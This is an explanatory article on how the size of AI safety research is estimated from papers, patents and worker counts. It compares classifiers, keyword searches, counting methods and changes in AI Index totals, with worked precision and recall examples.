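# Counting AI safety research: how papers, patents and workers are used to measure the size of the field

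## What is being counted when people measure AI research?

AI safety research is the part of artificial intelligence research that aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. Nobody keeps a register of it, so anyone who wants to estimate its size or growth has to count something such as papers, patents or jobs. Many estimates of the field's size come from bibliometrics, which measures research activity by counting publications, authors and citations.

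AI safety research has no agreed boundary. A broad definition includes robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change), explainability and unwanted bias in any AI system. A narrow definition covers only misalignment (a system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. A paper on racial bias in loan scoring counts as safety research only under the broad definition.

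People often cite three figures for the size of the field. *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of AI research. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study on the web forum LessWrong, puts the share at 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a 2025 count of about 1,100 people working in the field.

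These figures measure different things, so they aren't necessarily inconsistent. The 2% is a share of all English-language AI research, based on data that end in 2023, and uses a broad definition of AI safety. The 8.3% is a share of the papers accepted by two selective conferences in a single year, and uses a narrower definition that puts fairness and explainability in separate categories. A narrower definition should by itself produce a smaller share, so the higher figure must come from the venues, the later year, or the way each team sorted its papers. The 1,100 is a count, with no total from which to calculate a share.

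### The steps of a count

Every count of safety papers begins with a corpus, the full set of documents from which they are counted. ETO's *Documentation* describes a corpus of over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources, including arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication, and OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. The conference study used 55,794 accepted papers. A large corpus includes much applied work. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* estimates that roughly a tenth of English-language AI research has a medical application. Most applied papers enlarge the denominator of safety's share but add little to the safety count. A corpus of conference papers avoids that problem, but it leaves out preprints, workshop papers and reports, where much safety work appears.

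The next step is to remove duplicates, because one piece of research may appear as a preprint, as a conference paper and again in a second database, and could be counted three times. ETO's software first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts. It then treats two records as the same article if they match on at least two of four items: title, abstract, list of references, and DOI (a permanent code that identifies a publication). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also agree, and a further rule catches nearly identical texts from the same year. The merged record keeps the earliest date, so a preprint from December 2022 that a journal printed in 2023 counts for 2022, which affects calculations of annual growth.

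Analysts then have to decide which of the remaining documents are about AI. They can't read millions of abstracts, so they rely on keywords, subject tags, or a classifier, a program that decides from a document's text whether it belongs to a category. CSET compared several such methods and concluded that the choice affects the results. The number of AI papers is usually the denominator when calculating safety's share of AI research, and published totals differ a good deal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, within computer science only. ETO covers all disciplines, and its medical figures imply roughly two million English-language AI articles between 2019 and 2024, or more than 300,000 a year on average. If researchers published 5,000 safety papers in a year, that would be 1.9% of Stanford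 HAI's total and about 1.5% of ETO's yearly average.

The next step is to pick out the safety papers, and ETO concedes that there is "no objectively correct answer" for how to do this. Its staff wrote their own definition, labelled articles by hand and used the labels to build a classifier. The conference study gave each paper's title and abstract to a language model, which chose among four categories. The two methods could easily classify the same paper differently.

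AI research is also counted by author and country. A paper counts for the country of the organisation that the author lists on it, whatever the author's nationality. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends, gives the example of a professor who moves from Texas to Tokyo. Her old articles still count for the United States, and her new ones count for Japan. Many records lack this information. *OpenAlex*, a method note from the OECD's AI observatory, puts the share of AI publications with known affiliations at about 51%. In Stanford HAI's data, the share with no known country rose to 39.3% in 2024, probably because of changes in record-keeping. The American share of publications fell by 3 percentage points in the same year, but it is hard to say how much of that fall was due to a change in research output rather than changes in the database.

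What remains is to add up, which is simple for a worldwide total and less simple for a country or an author.

### How wrong can a classifier be?

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 AI papers, 50 of which are about safety. A classifier selects 60 papers and is right about 40 of them.

| | Truly about safety | Not about safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not selected | 10 | 930 | 940 |
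| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 documents belong to a category, and a method selects 60 documents, 40 of which belong to it. Precision is the share of the selected documents that belong to the category (40 out of 60, or 67%). Recall is the share of the documents in the category that the method selects (40 out of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of the documents outside the category that the method selects (20 out of 950, or 2.1%).

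The denominator is 1,000, so the classifier gives a safety share of 6%, while the true share is 5%. That is closer than a precision of 67% might suggest, because the 10 safety papers it missed offset half of the 20 papers it wrongly included. An analyst who knows both precision and recall can correct the count by multiplying the number of papers selected by precision and dividing by recall. Here that gives 60 × 0.667 ÷ 0.80 = 50, the true number.

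Even a false positive rate of 2.1% can greatly inflate the count of a rare category. If only 20 of the 1,000 papers are about safety, the same classifier finds 16 of them and wrongly includes about 21 of the other 980. Precision drops to 43%, and the reported share is 3.7% when the true share is 2%. A precision measured on a sample with many safety papers therefore does not apply to a corpus with few, and neither does the correction.

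In practice, a paper is "truly" about AI safety if a person read it and said so. ETO reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for its safety classifier, measured against its own staff's labels. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the same articles, their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time, which limits how certain the classifier's results can be.

### Sharing out the credit for a paper

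Full counting gives every country, organisation or author on a paper one whole credit for it. Fractional counting splits a single credit among the contributors. If a paper has two authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university, full counting gives the United States and China one credit each. Fractional counting gives the United States two thirds of a credit and China one third if the split is by author, or half each if it is by country.

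| Method | United States | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting, by author | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Fractional counting, by country | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

With authors as the unit, full counting would turn the same paper into three credits.

Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, explain why splitting credit by author is often better than splitting it by organisation. If nine of a paper's ten authors work at one organisation and the tenth works at another, a split by organisation gives each half the credit, while a split by author gives them 0.9 and 0.1. It is reasonable to guess that the nine did more of the work, though the paper doesn't prove it. Waltman and van Eck also recommend fractional counting for comparing citations between fields. Full counting credits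 a co-authored paper several times, which favours fields where large teams are common and their papers attract more citations.

Full counting is still widespread. One defence, noted in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), is that full and fractional counting measure different concepts. Full counting shows how many papers a country took part in, which is a sensible thing to measure. The usual complaint is that the countries' totals add up to more than the world total.

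ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, 21% of the total, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation, 12%. A paper with authors in both countries appears in both counts, so adding the percentages to get a combined share of a third would count every joint paper twice.

To get around this, the OECD publishes a fractional count alongside the raw one, according to the *OpenAlex* note. A paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France gives those countries 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses the same rule and acknowledges a limitation. Some authors hold posts in two countries, and their share of the credit depends on how OpenAlex recorded their affiliations.

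### Papers, patents and workers

Paper counts are used to measure output, meaning research that has been finished and made public. They are a poor guide to effort, since one researcher may put their name on ten papers in a year while another spends three years on one. They also miss research that companies and armed forces choose not to publish. Stanford HAI adds that the number of publications does not measure their quality.

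A patent application claims exclusive rights to an invention, such as a method or device. Applicants often file for the same invention in several countries, so analysts who want to count inventions group these filings into a patent family. Stanford HAI treats patents as evidence of applied innovation and commercial development. Patent counts can differ sharply from paper counts. For example, China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 but accounted for 17.8% of AI publications, or about 29% of those with a known country.

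A count of workers is a proxy for labour, and it may be a headcount or in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is the work of one full-time person or two half-time people. The difference between the two counts is large in a field with many part-time contributors. Twenty professors who each give a tenth of their time to safety count as twenty people but only two FTE, and all twenty names may appear on safety papers. The figure of 1,100 is in FTE.

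Counts of AI workers also depend heavily on the definition used. CSET estimated from employee profiles that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. This estimate is far below earlier ones of the AI workforce because CSET left out people who only use AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI may change. It is also more than twice the 220,520 AI authors and inventors that Stanford HAI reports for the United States in 2025. Stanford HAI's figure comes from a dataset that identifies people by visible output, such as research and new models. An engineer who builds AI systems for a bank and never publishes belongs in CSET's count but may well be missing from Stanford HAI's.

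Governments use such figures to plan. CSET made its estimate to inform training programmes and workforce policy, and the OECD publishes its counts through an observatory for policy-makers. Others use the figures to argue about priorities. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety as evidence that far more resources go into making AI powerful than into making it safe. The share of papers is a rough measure of the share of resources, since a paper can require anything from a few weeks of one student's time to a great deal of computing power.

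The conference study lists the funders that safety papers acknowledge. Based on the trends it found, it also recommends that future efforts improve the quality and relevance of safety research rather than only increase the number of papers and researchers.

People deciding where to work use the counts to judge whether a field is neglected, reasoning that one more person adds more where few already work. 80,000 Hours cites the figure of 1,100 but suspects it is too low, because it includes only organisations that openly call their work AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks. It compares that with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with some 3,000 to 4,000 employees, so its argument that the field is neglected does not depend on which number is right.

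## How is a paper identified as AI research?

AI safety's share of research is usually measured against the total number of AI papers, but there is no agreed way to count that total. Researchers disagree about where AI ends and where statistics or robotics begins, and most databases have no dependable label for AI papers. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compared four methods that CSET had used: keyword search, scores for how closely a paper's text resembles descriptions of research fields, a classifier trained on arXiv's subject labels, and clusters of papers that cite one another. It applied each method to 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards, all of which cite or are cited by at least one other publication.

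Whether a paper counts as AI research can depend on the method used to identify it. "Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference" appeared in 2014 at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's leading conferences. But a reader could easily take it for a statistics paper, because it is about how to draw sound conclusions from a sample that does not represent the population.

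### Four ways to sort a paper

A keyword search counts a paper as AI if its title or abstract contains any term on a list. CSET staff wrote lists of 104 English and 35 Chinese terms in 2019 and 2020. They started with obvious terms such as "machine learning", looked for other terms in the papers that contained them, and kept those that appeared mostly in relevant papers. The English list includes "neural network", "computer vision" and "speech recognition". The title of the selection-bias paper contains no term from the list, so the search finds the paper only if its abstract contains one.

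Field-of-study scores compare a paper's text with descriptions of research fields. The fields come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that closed in 2021, which had 19 broad fields such as computer science and biology, each divided into subfields. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, describe how CSET calculates the scores. Software takes the Wikipedia article on a field, along with text from the sources that the article cites, and turns it into a vector, which here is a list of 250 numbers representing the text's content. It does the same with the paper's title and abstract. If p is the paper's vector and f is the field's, then

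score = (p · f) / (|p| × |f|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is close to 1 when the texts are very similar and close to 0 when they have little in common.

In the 2023 comparison, CSET counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields. A paper with a fairly high score for machine learning can still be left out because three other subfields score higher. That could easily happen to the selection-bias paper, whose title has more in common with statistics. CSET gives non-English papers the average score of the papers they are linked to by citation, but this works for only about one in five, so most get no score.

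The arXiv classifier learns from the one or more subject labels that researchers choose when they post a paper on arXiv, which volunteer editors then check. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, used these labels as a working definition of AI, counting a paper if it had at least one of six: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems, or robotics. They trained a language model to predict from the title and abstract whether a paper has one of these labels, then ran it on papers that had never been on arXiv. CSET's 2023 version uses a newer model, SPECTER, which its developers had already trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. It works only on English text. Schoeberl and colleagues list the selection-bias paper among five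 examples of conference papers that the classifier missed.

ETO's Map of Science uses citations to group the literature into more than 120,000 clusters. CSET ran an older version of the arXiv classifier on the English-language papers in each cluster and the keyword search on the Chinese-language ones. If most of a cluster's papers were identified as AI, CSET counted every paper in it, whatever its language. The selection-bias paper would therefore count as AI if most of the papers in its cluster were about machine learning, even though the classifier does not label it as AI, but not if most were about epidemiology.

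### CSET's comparison

Schoeberl and colleagues also checked the methods on two smaller sets of papers. For arXiv papers, they could compare the results with arXiv's subject labels. The other set contained 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, all of which a method should ideally select.

| Method | Papers selected | Recall, conference papers | Precision, arXiv | Recall, arXiv | Share with a Chinese affiliation |
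|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2,489,773 | 50% | 79% | 62% | 44% |
| Field-of-study scores | 2,719,355 | 44% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| arXiv classifier | 2,711,210 | 81% | 89% | 87% | 38% |
| Citation clusters | 1,733,379 | 76% | 89% | 72% | 35% |

The field scores and the arXiv classifier selected almost the same number of papers, differing by about 8,000, or 0.3%. But the two selections share only 56% of their papers, so each contains about 1.2 million that the other lacks.

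About 5 million papers counted as AI research under at least one of the four methods, 2.6 million under at least two, and 595,000 under all four. AI research therefore made up between 0.8% and 7% of the corpus, depending on how many methods had to agree.

The choice of method also affects comparisons between countries. The share of papers with an American affiliation stayed at 13% or 14%, while the Chinese share ranged from 35% to 44%. China's output was therefore about 3.4 times America's according to the keyword search and 2.7 times according to the citation clusters. Language is probably part of the reason, since the keyword search includes Chinese terms. Of the papers it selected, 26% had a title or abstract in Chinese, compared with 19% for the arXiv classifier.

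The arXiv classifier did best in both tests, but the tests favoured it. Its precision of 89% and recall of 87% come from papers that CSET had kept out of the training data but that came from the same website and had the same kind of labels. The training data also included many of the papers in the conference test. The keyword search and the field scores had no such advantage, so the true gap between the methods may be smaller than the table suggests. The result also depends on which conference papers are in the test. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) tested an arXiv-trained classifier on about 51,000 papers from the same 13 conferences and found a recall of 73% rather than 81%.

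The conference test can also count correct rejections as errors. One of the five missed papers that Schoeberl and colleagues list is a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, from a conference on the World Wide Web, and the classifier was probably right to reject it. Nor can the test detect false positives, because every paper in it is supposed to be about AI, so a method that selected every paper ever written would have a recall of 100%.

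Some of the errors come from disagreement about what counts as AI. Information retrieval, the science behind search engines, is not among the six arXiv labels. Dunham and colleagues found that only 42% of arXiv papers with information retrieval as their main subject also had one of those labels. But CSET's list of AI conferences includes SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval. In the 2024 test, the arXiv-trained classifier identified 21% of SIGIR's papers as AI, compared with 93% of those at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

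CSET also had no expert labels for the full corpus, so it couldn't measure the classifier's precision outside arXiv. About 16% of the arXiv test papers were about AI, and the published precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 2%. If the classifier made errors at the same rates in a corpus where only 4% of papers were about AI, its precision would drop from 89% to about 64%. The real figure is probably higher, because a general corpus includes many papers on subjects such as surgery and history, which are easier to tell apart from AI than the mathematics and physics on arXiv.

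CSET recommended the arXiv classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese text. ETO built its safety classifier on the arXiv classifier, so errors in identifying AI papers can carry over into the count of safety papers.

### Why keyword lists age

Dunham and colleagues tested an early version of CSET's keyword list, written in spring 2019, on arXiv papers from each year between 2010 and 2019. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

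F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Across all years, the list had a precision of 76% and a recall of 43%, for an F1 of 0.55. Its F1 was highest for papers from 2019, at 0.61, and was lower for each earlier year. The staff who wrote the list knew the vocabulary of 2019, but researchers in 2010 often used other terms.

The list presumably also gets worse at identifying papers from later years. Neither the 2019 list nor the longer one in the 2023 comparison contains "large language model", so a paper that uses this phrase but none of the listed terms would not be counted.

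If the share of AI papers that a list finds changes over time, estimates of growth can be distorted. Suppose the true number of AI papers rises from 10,000 to 40,000 over a decade, and a list finds 30% of them in the first year and 45% in the last. The count then rises sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000, while the true number rises fourfold.

The arXiv classifier also did better on recent papers, mainly because most of its training papers were recent. But it is easier to keep up to date than a keyword list, since authors label new papers on arXiv every day and CSET can retrain the classifier on them. People have to revise a keyword list by hand, and experts may not agree on the revisions. The publisher Elsevier cut 800,000 candidate terms to 797 for its list, but the outside experts it consulted could not agree on a common set. Elsevier ended up using software to weigh the terms. When Dunham and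 colleagues adapted that approach to arXiv, it had an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.84 for their classifier.

### A more systematic keyword search

In *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021) tried to make keyword search depend less on the judgement of whoever chooses the keywords. They used Web of Science, a database that mainly covers journals.

One group of researchers started by collecting papers that were clearly AI research. A search for "artificial intelligence" returned 24,807 records. They kept the 9,422 in computing and robotics categories, read the titles and abstracts, and removed 818 that were about applications. They then added 32,640 records from 19 specialist journals and took 214 candidate terms from the keywords of all these papers.

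Ten of the terms became the core of the search: "artificial intelligence" and nine others that often appeared with it, such as "machine learning" and "expert system". For each of the other 204 terms, Liu and colleagues calculated a hit ratio. If A is the set of papers that the core terms find and B is the set that the candidate term finds, then

hit ratio = |A ∩ B| / |B|

The hit ratio is the share of a candidate term's papers that the core terms also find. Liu and colleagues accepted a term if its ratio was at least 70% and rejected it if the ratio was 30% or less. For terms in between, they read 25 abstracts of papers that the candidate found and the core terms missed, and accepted the term if more than half were about AI. "Adaptive learning" had a ratio of 40% and was rejected because only 12 of the 25 abstracts were about AI. "Multiple kernel learning", a machine-learning technique, had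 a ratio of 37% and was accepted because all 25 were. Liu and colleagues accepted 28 terms on their ratio alone and 61 after reading abstracts, and rejected 115.

The abbreviation "AI" was one of the terms that failed, with a ratio of about 17%. It has many other meanings in science. More than 10,500 records in Web of Science contain both "AI" and "artificial insemination".

The hit ratio undervalues search terms from branches of AI that have their own vocabulary. "Computer vision" had a ratio of 29%, so Liu and colleagues rejected it without reading any abstracts, although it is on CSET's keyword list and is one of the six arXiv labels. They recovered some of the missed papers by adding every paper in Web of Science's AI category.

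Liu and colleagues then ran their search and three earlier ones on the same set of journal articles, published between 2010 and May 2020.

| Search | Articles found |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: the phrase "artificial intelligence" only | 13,310 |
| Zhou and colleagues: a short list extended with expert help | 57,993 |
| Liu and colleagues | 337,174 |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | 532,314 |

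The largest total is 40 times the smallest. If 2,000 of the articles were about safety, they would make up 15% of AI research by the smallest total and 0.4% by the largest.

WIPO's total is so high partly because its list includes "logistic regression", "hidden Markov model" and "fuzzy logic". Logistic regression is a standard statistical technique that medical researchers use all the time. These three terms brought in 195,477 articles, and a manual check of the largest groups, in public health and medicine, found very few about AI. Liu and colleagues argue that their own search balances precision and recall better. That seems plausible, but their evidence comes from overlaps between searches and from spot checks, which are hard to compare with CSET's error rates. The selection-bias paper is a conference paper, so it could not appear in any of the four totals.

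### Language models as labellers

Asking experts to label thousands of papers is expensive. Toney-Wails and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could do it instead. They gave titles and abstracts from arXiv to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now several generations old, and asked whether each paper was about AI. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 5,000 papers, but GPT-4 labelled only 2,500 because it cost about 20 times as much to use.

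They tried nine versions of the instructions. Whether the model was told to act as a reader, a researcher or an expert made little difference. Asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer "AI" only when confident accounted for most of the rise in its accuracy from between 76% and 79% to about 92%. GPT-4 reached 94%.

These figures are less impressive than they seem. About 84% of the arXiv papers in the study had none of the six AI labels, so a program that always answered "not AI" would be right 84% of the time on a sample with the same mix. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than that when given the simplest instructions. GPT-4 labelled 99% of machine-learning papers correctly, but Toney-Wails and colleagues suspect that it may have memorised some of the data, since arXiv is public and could have been in its training data.

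Toney-Wails and colleagues used GPT to label about 76,000 papers from OpenAlex and trained a cheaper classifier on the results, because running a chatbot on every paper in a large database would have been too expensive. This classifier found 82% of the papers from the 13 leading conferences, compared with 73% for the arXiv-trained classifier and 48% for one trained on OpenAlex's automatic topic tags. At AAAI, where the selection-bias paper appeared, the GPT-trained classifier found 89% of papers and the arXiv-trained one 88%. The gap was much larger at SIGIR, where they found 59% and 21%, probably because GPT's labels covered more kinds of work than the six arXiv subjects.

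It is unclear whether the new classifier would produce a better count. When Toney-Wails and colleagues checked it against GPT's labels, its precision was 70%, meaning that GPT had labelled three in ten of the papers the classifier selected as not AI. The conference test can't detect this problem. Some of the gain in recall may come just from selecting more papers.

CSET later used a language model to identify papers on narrower topics. Aiken and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarize each paper in one sentence and then classify, from the summary, whether the paper was about developing large language models. This method found 58,764 such papers published since 2010. In a random sample the team labelled by hand, precision was 88% and recall was 100%.

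### The AI Index totals

Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index is a common source for the total number of AI papers. Stanford HAI starts with the English-language papers that OpenAlex classes as computer science. It then runs them through the CSO Classifier, a program that uses an ontology (a structured map) of 15,000 computing topics and 166,000 relationships between them. The program looks for the names of topics in a paper's title and abstract, adds related topics based on the meaning of the words, removes topics that don't fit with the rest, and adds the broader areas that the remaining topics belong to. A paper on prompt engineering can therefore count as AI even if it never uses the term "artificial intelligence".

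The result for 2024 was 257,890 AI publications, or 40.9% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex. The total for 2013 was about 102,000.

Restricting the count to computer science leaves out some AI research. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says its count may miss work that uses AI methods in fields such as the social sciences. The restriction probably also excludes many papers on AI law and policy, some of which are about safety. An analyst who includes such papers in a safety count and divides by the AI Index total will overstate safety's share of AI research.

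Stanford HAI adopted this method in 2025. Before that, it used data from CSET, which changed its sources and methods between the 2023 and 2024 editions. Each edition gives an exact total only for its latest year, but the previous year's total can be calculated from the growth rate. The table marks these calculated totals with "about".

| Year | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
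|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 496,010 | about 240,000 | | |
| 2022 | | 242,290 | about 203,000 | |
| 2023 | | | 242,740 | about 243,000 |
| 2024 | | | | 257,890 |

The editions show the totals for 2018 to 2020 only as points on a chart. A rough interpolation, which assumes the number of papers grew at a constant rate between 2013 and 2022, gives about 150,000 papers for 2018 under the current method.

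The move to OpenAlex lowered the total for 2022 by 16%, from 242,290 to about 203,000. The earlier change at CSET had a much larger effect. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted 496,010 publications in English and Chinese for 2021. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) also covered both languages, but its figures imply about half as many for the same year. The number of conference papers in 2021 fell from 85,094 in the 2023 edition to 31,629 in the 2024 edition. The 2023 edition showed conference papers declining since 2019, while the 2024 edition showed them rising from 22,727 in 2020 to 31,629 in 2021.

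Totals from different editions therefore shouldn't be combined into one series. Comparing the 2022 total from the 2024 edition with the 2023 total from the 2025 edition suggests that AI research grew by 0.2% in a year. According to the 2025 edition alone, it grew by 19.7%.

The statistics website Our World in Data also publishes a series based on CSET's data. In October 2025, *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) covered research in English and Chinese, but by April 2026, *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) covered only articles with an English title or abstract. Our World in Data calculates the world total from CSET's full counts for each country, so an article with authors in two countries appears to be counted twice.

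## What happens when safety papers are found by keyword?

Finding safety papers by keyword is harder than finding AI papers, because "machine learning" means much the same thing everywhere in science, while most of the words that safety researchers use have several meanings. In safety research, "alignment" concerns an AI system's aims. In medical imaging, it means lining up two pictures of the same body part, such as an MRI and a CT scan. Biologists align DNA sequences, and translation researchers align the words of a sentence with their counterparts in another language. Researchers in all three fields use machine learning, so adding "machine learning" to the search does not exclude their papers.

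"Bias" can mean unfair treatment of a group of people, but statisticians use it for any systematic error in an estimate. People who make cars, run factories or test drugs are also concerned with "safety", and many of them now publish papers on machine learning. "Robust" is often used only to praise a method.

Much relevant work also uses none of these words. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) start part of their literature search in *AI Safety for Everyone* from 11 papers they consider highly influential in AI safety. One is "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a 2000 paper on working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. Another is a survey of machine unlearning, or making a model forget some of its training data. Neither title contains "safety", "alignment" or "robust", so a search for those words can find the papers only through their abstracts or keywords.

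Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, give some idea of how many false matches to expect. They took 37,260 English abstracts from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, and kept the 1,089 that matched at least two of seven keywords: "alignment", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforcement", "preferences" and "sociotechnical". They then used software to group these papers by topic and removed groups that were clearly about something else, such as medicine or code generation. Three people read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and judged 497 to be about alignment.

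The keywords alone would therefore have more than doubled the count, assuming the discarded groups contained few alignment papers. Dönmez and Falenska had already dropped the keyword "norm", which brought in too many irrelevant papers, probably because a norm in mathematics is the size of a vector. Requiring two matches also helped, but it excluded any abstract that mentioned alignment and none of the other six terms. Nobody read those abstracts, so the number of alignment papers among them is unknown.

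*Brainrot* (2026), a study of AI risks that its authors consider overlooked, includes a keyword search of papers at leading AI conferences. There were thousands of results, too many to check by hand, so the search used specific phrases such as "child abuse" and "child harassment" instead of "child". These phrases exclude many irrelevant papers, but they could also exclude a study of whether chatbots give children dangerous advice.

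### An early count

In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) tried to measure the field because earlier surveys had described it without counting anything. They defined AI safety as research on techniques for building AI that benefits humans, which is even looser than the broad definition because it does not specify which harms count.

The study divided the field into areas, including privacy and verifiability, and searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Scopus and Web of Science are curated databases of academic publications, while Google Scholar covers almost anything on the web that looks scholarly. An appendix lists the queries, so other people can rerun them.

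Juric and colleagues wanted about 90% precision in each area, meaning that about 90% of the search results would be relevant. They dropped verifiability because too many of its results were irrelevant. Verification can mean proving that a system will stay within certain limits, which is clearly relevant to safety, but the word is also common in other parts of computing. The final data therefore come from searches that did not target this work.

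A precision target can also favour small searches over large ones. Suppose one query returns 500 papers, 95% of them relevant, and another returns 5,000, 60% of them relevant. A rule requiring 90% precision would accept the first query, which finds 475 relevant papers, and reject the second, which finds 3,000. The rule limits the share of irrelevant papers but does not measure recall.

For every area except privacy, the queries searched all fields of a record rather than just the title, abstract and keywords. Depending on the database, those fields can include the reference list, so a paper may match because it cites something with a matching title. *Expectations vs Reality* (2025), a review of AI in software testing, describes a similar problem with full-text searches, where including "artificial intelligence" returned many papers unrelated to AI. The reviewers suspected that some matched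 because of general statements about AI on the web pages that hosted them, and warned that such errors could lead people to overestimate the amount of AI research.

Juric and colleagues give charts by year, shares of document types, and counts for journals and keywords, but no overall total. The keyword "machine learning" appeared on 3,052 records, so the collection presumably held at least that many. These figures can show which subjects and journals were prominent in 2020, but not how many safety papers there were.

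### A search followed by reading

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a keyword search only to find candidates, and then read them. They searched titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science and Scopus, and finished on 1 November 2023. A paper had to match at least one term from each of three groups:

- **AI:** terms such as "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "reinforcement learning".
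- **Safety:** safe\*, robust\* or align\*, where the asterisk stands for any ending, so that safe\* also finds "safety" and "safer".
- **Life cycle:** words for the design, deployment, operation or removal of a system, such as "design", model\*, data\*, train\*, operat\* and delet\*.

The life-cycle group probably excludes few papers, since almost every abstract about machine learning contains "model" or "data". The AI group leaves out "deep learning", "neural network" and "language model", so the search would miss a paper on the safety of language models that never mentions AI or machine learning.

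Removing duplicates left 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from snowball sampling, which means following citations from a few starting papers to others. The 2,666 is surprisingly low. Liu and colleagues' search found 337,174 AI articles in Web of Science for a period of just over ten years. If only one in a hundred of those contained "safe", "robust" or "align" in some form, there would be about 3,400. The search probably had a further restriction that the method section does not mention, so rerunning the printed query might give a very different number.

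Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened the 2,783 papers by title and abstract, then by full text. They rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and papers whose findings applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, or about 14%. The precision of the search may be higher than that, because some of the rejected papers may have been about safety in a single application, such as a particular kind of vehicle.

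The 383 papers were sorted into eight groups by the type of risk they address. The largest group was about noise and outliers, for example how to train a classifier when some of the labels are wrong. The second largest was about lack of monitoring, which includes work on explaining what a model is doing, and the third was about badly specified systems. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, includes work on agents that interfere with their own reward signal and the few papers that directly discuss existential risk, meaning the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

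Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much wider than existential risk and continues a long tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In their view, treating safety as mainly about existential risk may exclude researchers who care about other problems and mislead the public about what the field does. It could also turn people who doubt existential risk against safety measures in general. They still think existential risk is important to research.

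The review is good evidence that a lot of peer-reviewed safety work is about ordinary failures of present-day systems, because every paper had to give safety as a motivation, not just contain the word "robust". It is weaker evidence about proportions, because robust\* was one of only three safety terms, and papers on noise and outliers are especially likely to use it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and included preprints only through snowball sampling. Work on existential risk often appears in forums and preprints, so its share of the field is probably higher than its share of the 383 papers.

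### Changing one search term

The table below shows which of six invented papers match the safety part of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's query, and how the matches change when robust\* is removed or interpretab\* is added. All six papers mention machine learning and models, and their only safety terms are the ones in their titles.

| Invented paper | Original query | Without robust\* | With interpretab\* added |
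|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classification of X-rays with noisy labels | Found | Missed | Found |
| Safe and robust control of a robot arm | Found | Found | Found |
| Aligning MRI and CT scans | Found | Found | Found |
| Interpretability of a language model's inner workings | Missed | Missed | Found |
| An interpretable model of hospital readmissions | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Agents that exploit flaws in their reward function | Missed | Missed | Missed |
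| **Papers found** | **3** | **2** | **5** |

Removing a search term loses only the papers that no other term finds. Without robust\*, the X-ray paper drops out, but the robot-arm paper stays because it also contains "safe". In the real review, removing robust\* would probably have affected the noise-and-outliers group most.

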